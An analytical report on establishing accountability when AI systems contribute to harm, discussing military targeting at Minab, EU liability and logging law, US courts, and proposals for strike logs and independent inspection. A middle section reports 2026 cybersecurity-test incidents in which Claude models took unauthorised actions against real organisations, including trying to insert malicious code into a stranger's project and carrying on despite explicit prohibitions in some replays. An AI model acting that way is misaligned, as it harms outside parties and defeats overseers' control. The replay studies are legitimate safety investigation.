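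Neither database can show the rate at which a system causes harm, because calculating it requires knowing how often people used the system and having a similar chance of detecting each harm. Suppose a chatbot and a targeting program each contribute to 100 deaths. Families find the chatbot's messages on their relatives' phones, and 40 of those deaths reach the press. A leak reveals two of the deaths involving the targeting program. A database would then show 20 times as many deaths for the chatbot, although the true numbers are equal.

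## Disclosure by law and the accountability of developers

The records that would show what Maven contributed in Minab are on military computers, if anyone kept them. Reporters can't force the Pentagon to release them. Courts, regulators and legislatures can sometimes compel disclosure, but only from someone who has the records.

### Who holds the record

In the invented air strike, several organisations hold parts of the evidence.

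| Record | Usual holder |
|---|---|
| Target file, approval times, other sources the officer opened | Operator |
| Design of the screen, default settings, known faults | Integrator |
| Model versions, training data, test results | Developer |
| Text sent to the model, and its replies | Whoever runs the servers |
| The officer's reasons | Nobody, unless she wrote them down |

The AI company can keep a copy of every request if the air force sends its intelligence reports to the company's servers, but it may not even know how often officers use the model if the air force runs it on a closed military network. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted that his company is in roughly the latter situation with regard to Iran.

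A usage policy, the list of uses that a developer forbids, is a much weaker safeguard on a closed network. The developer can search for forbidden requests on its own servers and close the account responsible, but on someone else's servers it has only the customer's promise to comply. The refusals it trained into the model still apply there, but it won't learn whether they worked.

Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) quotes Amodei's argument that the strike did not cross Anthropic's red lines, whether or not the military used Claude, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". A company that can't see how officers used its model has to take it on trust that a human made the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, gave a general assurance that humans "will always make final decisions on what to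 shoot", according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

It is also easy to respect the red line without preventing much harm. An officer who approves a target in fifteen seconds has made the final decision, even if she would never have considered the building without the model. The policy is more useful after someone outside the company discovers a breach, because it gives the company grounds to act, as Microsoft did when it cut off an Israeli unit's services.

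### What Anthropic learned from its own records

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show what investigators can do with full records. In both, Claude models took unauthorised actions against real systems during cybersecurity tests in which they had to find hidden data on a simulated network.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. The prompts had told the models they were offline, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did. The search missed some, and in August the company found a fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481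 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. By September it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said.

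One experiment supports the new explanation particularly well. Researchers took the system outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the most serious incident and showed each one separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. So a log can record a model's stated reasons accurately and still be a poor guide to why it acted, as an officer's account of his own decisions can be.

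### Replaying the scenario with different facts

The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

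AISI's researchers then replayed that run with different facts (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). During a long task, a model writes summaries of its own progress. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack, edited it and let the model continue. Another program simulated the outside world, so nothing reached the internet.

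The edits added as many as 16 clarifications, each indicating either that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test or that the model was on the real internet. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 replays with the full set. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, about four clarifications were enough for the model to usually answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, the model still continued in three of 25 replays.

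This is a but-for test that an investigator can run. Clearer information about the maintainer would not have stopped the attack, so its absence was not a but-for cause. An explicit prohibition usually would have stopped it, since it reduced the attack rate from 100% to 12%. By the formula for comparing two rates, the absence of a prohibition made the difference in at least 88% of the replays. With only 25 replays, the true attack rate under the prohibition could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30%.

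Anthropic's replays of its own incident had a similar result. Hints that the target was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge this but did not significantly change what it did. One unambiguous line identifying the system as live on the public internet always stopped the original plan, though in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the model's context, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

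Where a fact appears in a text can therefore matter as much as whether it appears. If a language model summarised an old intelligence file on the school in Minab, an investigator would need to know whether and where the date appeared in the text.

Researchers can also keep the situation fixed and change the model. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. If a newer model is the fair replacement, using it would have prevented at least 63% of the harmful runs ((80 − 30) / 80). That share would measure the developer's contribution. The people who set up the test may still be responsible, because Anthropic also believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Under the NESS test, both the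 choice of model and the internet access count as causes.

Newer models behaved better, but they also more often suspected that they were in a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether this explained the better behaviour. This seriously weakens the comparison between models. They left one OpenAI model out of the replay analysis because it so often recognised the simulation. A model that recognises a replay may not repeat what it did in the real event.

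A replay is also never an exact copy. The original summary in AISI's incident used words such as "persona" for real people, and the researchers replaced these with neutral terms in every version, including the one without clarifications. The replays began after the model had started work on the attack, so they test what would have made it stop but provide little evidence about what would have prevented it from starting.

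### From a replay to a bombed house

To replay the invented air strike, an investigator would need the same version of the program, inputs and settings. She would then replace the four-year-old map with a current one. Suppose the program recommends the house in 90 of 100 runs with the old map and in 20 of 100 with the new one. The probability that the old map was responsible for the recommendation is then at least (90 − 20) / 90, or about 78%.

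But the officer made the decision, and nobody can rerun her. The approval log offers a rough substitute. Suppose officers strike 80% of the houses that the program recommends and 10% of similar houses that it does not. The chance of a strike with the old map is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

and with the new map it is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

The probability that the old map made the difference to the strike is at least (73 − 24) / 73, or 67%. That is lower than 78% because some strikes would have gone ahead without a recommendation, but it would still satisfy a civil court. The calculation assumes that the map affects the officer only through the recommendation, which would be wrong if she also looked at the map.

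For Minab, this would take cooperation between organisations with little reason to help outsiders. The military has the inputs, Palantir has the product's design, and Anthropic has the old versions of Claude.

### A claim under the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), does more than any other law to open such records in civilian cases. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from a defective product whether or not they were careless, and it expressly counts software as a product. It covers products first sold or used in the EU after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, and free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

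Suppose an ambulance service in an EU country uses a program that ranks emergency calls, and a dispatcher approves each ranking. An AI company's language model summarises the calls. A man phones with chest pain, the program ranks him near the bottom, and the ambulance takes 40 minutes to arrive instead of eight. He dies of a heart attack, and his widow sues the company that sells the program.

The claimant has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. At first she has only the recording of the call and the time the ambulance arrived. If she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can keep trade secrets confidential.

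If the company hands over the summary and it leaves out the chest pain, she has good evidence of a defect. The court will then presume that the defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect, as a death from an untreated heart attack is. If the company refuses to disclose the evidence it has, the court will presume that the program was defective. The company may rebut either presumption.

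The widow's case is harder if the company never kept the summary. The duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company with no record may not have breached it. This gives companies a reason to keep fewer records. The court must still presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the widow shows that what she alleges is likely. She could also argue that a law required the company to keep logs for safety, since breaking a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm is another ground for presuming a defect.

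A presumption helps less when the other side has good evidence. Suppose 40 of every 100 such patients die when the ambulance takes eight minutes, and 70 die when it takes 40 minutes. If a delay never saves anyone, the probability that the delay killed him is (70 − 40) / 70, or about 43%. The company could use that figure to argue that he would probably have died anyway. National courts will have to decide whether such a statistic is enough to rebut the presumption.

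Under the directive, the company, as the manufacturer, could not reduce its liability to the victim by blaming the acts or omissions of the dispatcher or any other third party. In Florida, by contrast, jurors could assign a third of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver. The AI company may also be liable as the maker of a defective component, unless it proves that the defect came from the design of the larger product. For example, if the program cut off the last 30 seconds of every call before passing it to the language model, the model may have correctly summarised what it received. Neither company can escape liability by arguing that a later software update under its control introduced the defect.

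The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as injury, but the directive does not cover a stopped benefit or a wrongful detention by itself. The people whom welfare algorithms flagged in Sweden and Rotterdam would therefore gain little from it.

Most families of people killed in air strikes would not either. The directive has no explicit exemption for military products, but it covers only products supplied or put into service in the EU. European courts also usually apply the law of the place where the damage occurred.

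A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over fault in using AI as well as in making it. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the system produced. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Each country's own law still governs suits against an operator, such as the ambulance service.

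### European duties to log and report

A court can order disclosure of a log only if one exists. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. These include programs that rank emergency calls and many that police and welfare offices use. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that it postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 if they are stand-alone, and to 2 August 2028 if they are built into regulated products.

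Six months is also too short for the cases that outsiders investigate. Two years passed before anyone publicly connected Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's death with AI, and lawyers in the Key Largo case waited more than five years for the crash data. The Product Liability Directive gives victims three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A company could therefore lawfully delete its logs long before the deadline to sue.

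The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths that a high-risk system led to directly or indirectly. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, or ten if someone has died. Until they have informed the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule would have been useful in the Key Largo case, where the car marked its copy of the evidence for deletion.

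The reporting duty is in a different chapter from the logging rules, but it will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the rules that define the high-risk systems it covers start to apply. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.

The reporting duty depends on the provider finding a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A developer that can't see how customers use its model may never find either, so the lack of a report would be weak evidence that no harm had occurred.

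None of this covers the hypothetical air strike, because the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. In the EU, a log may help someone whom police arrest because of a program's risk score, but the family of someone whom an army bombs because of a similar score will not benefit from one.

### American courts and Congress

In an American lawsuit, discovery lets each side demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. But a judge can dismiss the case before discovery if the complaint does not contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. Relatives of someone killed in Minab could cite Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon review in their complaint, but most families of people killed in air strikes could show only that the military used the software somewhere in the campaign.

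The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilian engineers killed in a bomber crash. The widows wanted the accident report, but the Air Force refused to release it, saying that the aircraft had been testing secret equipment. The justices upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed nothing important about the equipment.

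The state secrets privilege can protect companies too. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit against a Boeing subsidiary accused of helping to arrange secret CIA flights of detainees. The government had intervened, and the judges ruled six to five that the case could not go ahead without risking the disclosure of state secrets.

Military contractors have a further defence. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision about a helicopter hatch, a company has generally not been liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned of any dangers known to it but not to the government. The defence fits equipment of that kind better than a language model that the developer designed for the general public and updates every few months. An integrator that configured a product to the military's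 instructions would have a stronger claim to the defence than the developer of the model inside it.

The closest precedent for Minab is an earlier American attack on Iranian civilians, in 1988, when the warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner and killed 290 people. Relatives sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's computerised air defence system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat, so no jury considered whether the system was defective. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection covers contractors who depart from the military's instructions, but it remains a serious obstacle to suing a company over an air strike.

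The remaining route to disclosure is through Congress. In March, Democratic senators asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to clarify any use of AI in choosing the target, according to Chatham House. By late June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the proposal to limit his travel money until he released the Minab report, Amnesty International USA reported, but committee approval alone does not make the proposal law.

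Even a full release of the report would show only what the military's investigators chose to examine. If they never compared the compound's position on the target list before and after Maven processed it, the report won't show whether Maven changed that position. Lawmakers would learn more by demanding both the report and particular records, such as Maven's ranking and the warnings on the officers' screens.

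### Whether the operator alone should answer

Some argue that the operator who decides on a strike must answer for it. The laws of war require those who plan and order attacks to verify targets. Bo adds that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires. On this view, tracing the software's part is often unnecessary. Amnesty International USA argues that the US failed to take all feasible precautions in Minab "whether the Pentagon used artificial intelligence or not".

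The argument works well for Minab, where the building was visibly a school and officials reportedly ignored warnings about old data, so a prosecutor might not need Maven's logs. The argument works even better for Lavender, because the Israeli army developed the program, set its threshold and decided how little to check.

Blaming only the operator works badly when the operator can't or won't answer. Asked about the strike that killed al-Rawi, the US military said it had "no way of knowing" whether it was among the strikes in which it had acknowledged using AI. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft was working with it on storing data, but Microsoft later found otherwise. Blaming only the operator also leaves a faulty product in use elsewhere. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, according to Chatham House. If Maven makes it too easy to miss that data is old, punishing American officers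 won't fix the version NATO uses.

Others argue that a developer who sells systems for targeting must keep the means to trace their effects. The Microsoft case supports this view, because the company learned from a newspaper what its customer was doing. The Key Largo case does too. A jury could judge the software there because the victims' lawyers had recovered the car's record of the crash.

Tracing an AI system's part in a strike requires a targeting product that can't run without writing a log, and an army that agrees to let an inspector read it. The developer doesn't need to hold the log, which matters because an army will not let a software company watch it choose targets. A company with a copy of every target file would attract foreign spy services. A developer that sold a targeting product without such a log would then be at fault for its design, even if it never knew about any strike.

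The duty should depend on how closely a product is tied to targeting and how much control the seller keeps. Nvidia could not reasonably trace each small computer that a reseller sells, including the one Ukrainian officials found in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage. Palantir builds a product for targeting, and Anthropic let the Pentagon use its model in that product, so both could have made a log and an inspection clause conditions of the sale. A company that insists on these terms when its rivals don't may lose the contract, which is a good reason to put them in procurement rules.

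### Logs, casualty reviews and access

A log for each strike would record the version of every program, the data it received, its output, what the officer saw and opened, and when she approved the target. Storing the logs would cost little, since a thousand targets a day at ten megabytes each come to ten gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Secrecy is a stronger objection than cost, but the military could keep the log and send an outside body, such as a court, only a hash value computed from it each day. The hash would expose tampering without revealing anything about the targets. A log still can't show what the officer was thinking, and someone would need the power to demand it.

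The easiest proposal to carry out is to ask about AI in every review of civilian casualties, which the US has not done so far, according to Airwars. A single yes-or-no question would not help much, because the answer will nearly always be yes if software plays some part in nearly every strike. The reviewer should record separately whether a program first identified the target, whether the program's information was wrong, and whether anyone checked it against another source. The answers would mostly show that AI was used, but investigators could use them to decide which deaths to examine for evidence that AI contributed.

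Independent access is the hardest of these proposals to obtain and the only one that would let an outsider run a replay. The access arrangements for the 2026 incidents offer a model. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts while a larger group worked from redacted ones, and AISI gave METR access for an independent review. For its own incidents, Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Both arrangements were voluntary, and neither involved military secrets.

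For a strike such as Minab, an inspector with a security clearance could do the same work inside the military and publish only narrow findings. She could say whether Maven ranked the compound, whether the screen showed the age of the data, and whether a replay with current imagery still recommended the site. None of that would reveal much about American intelligence methods. She would also need the versions of Maven and Claude that officers used in February, so Palantir and Anthropic would have to be ordered to preserve them before either company deletes them.
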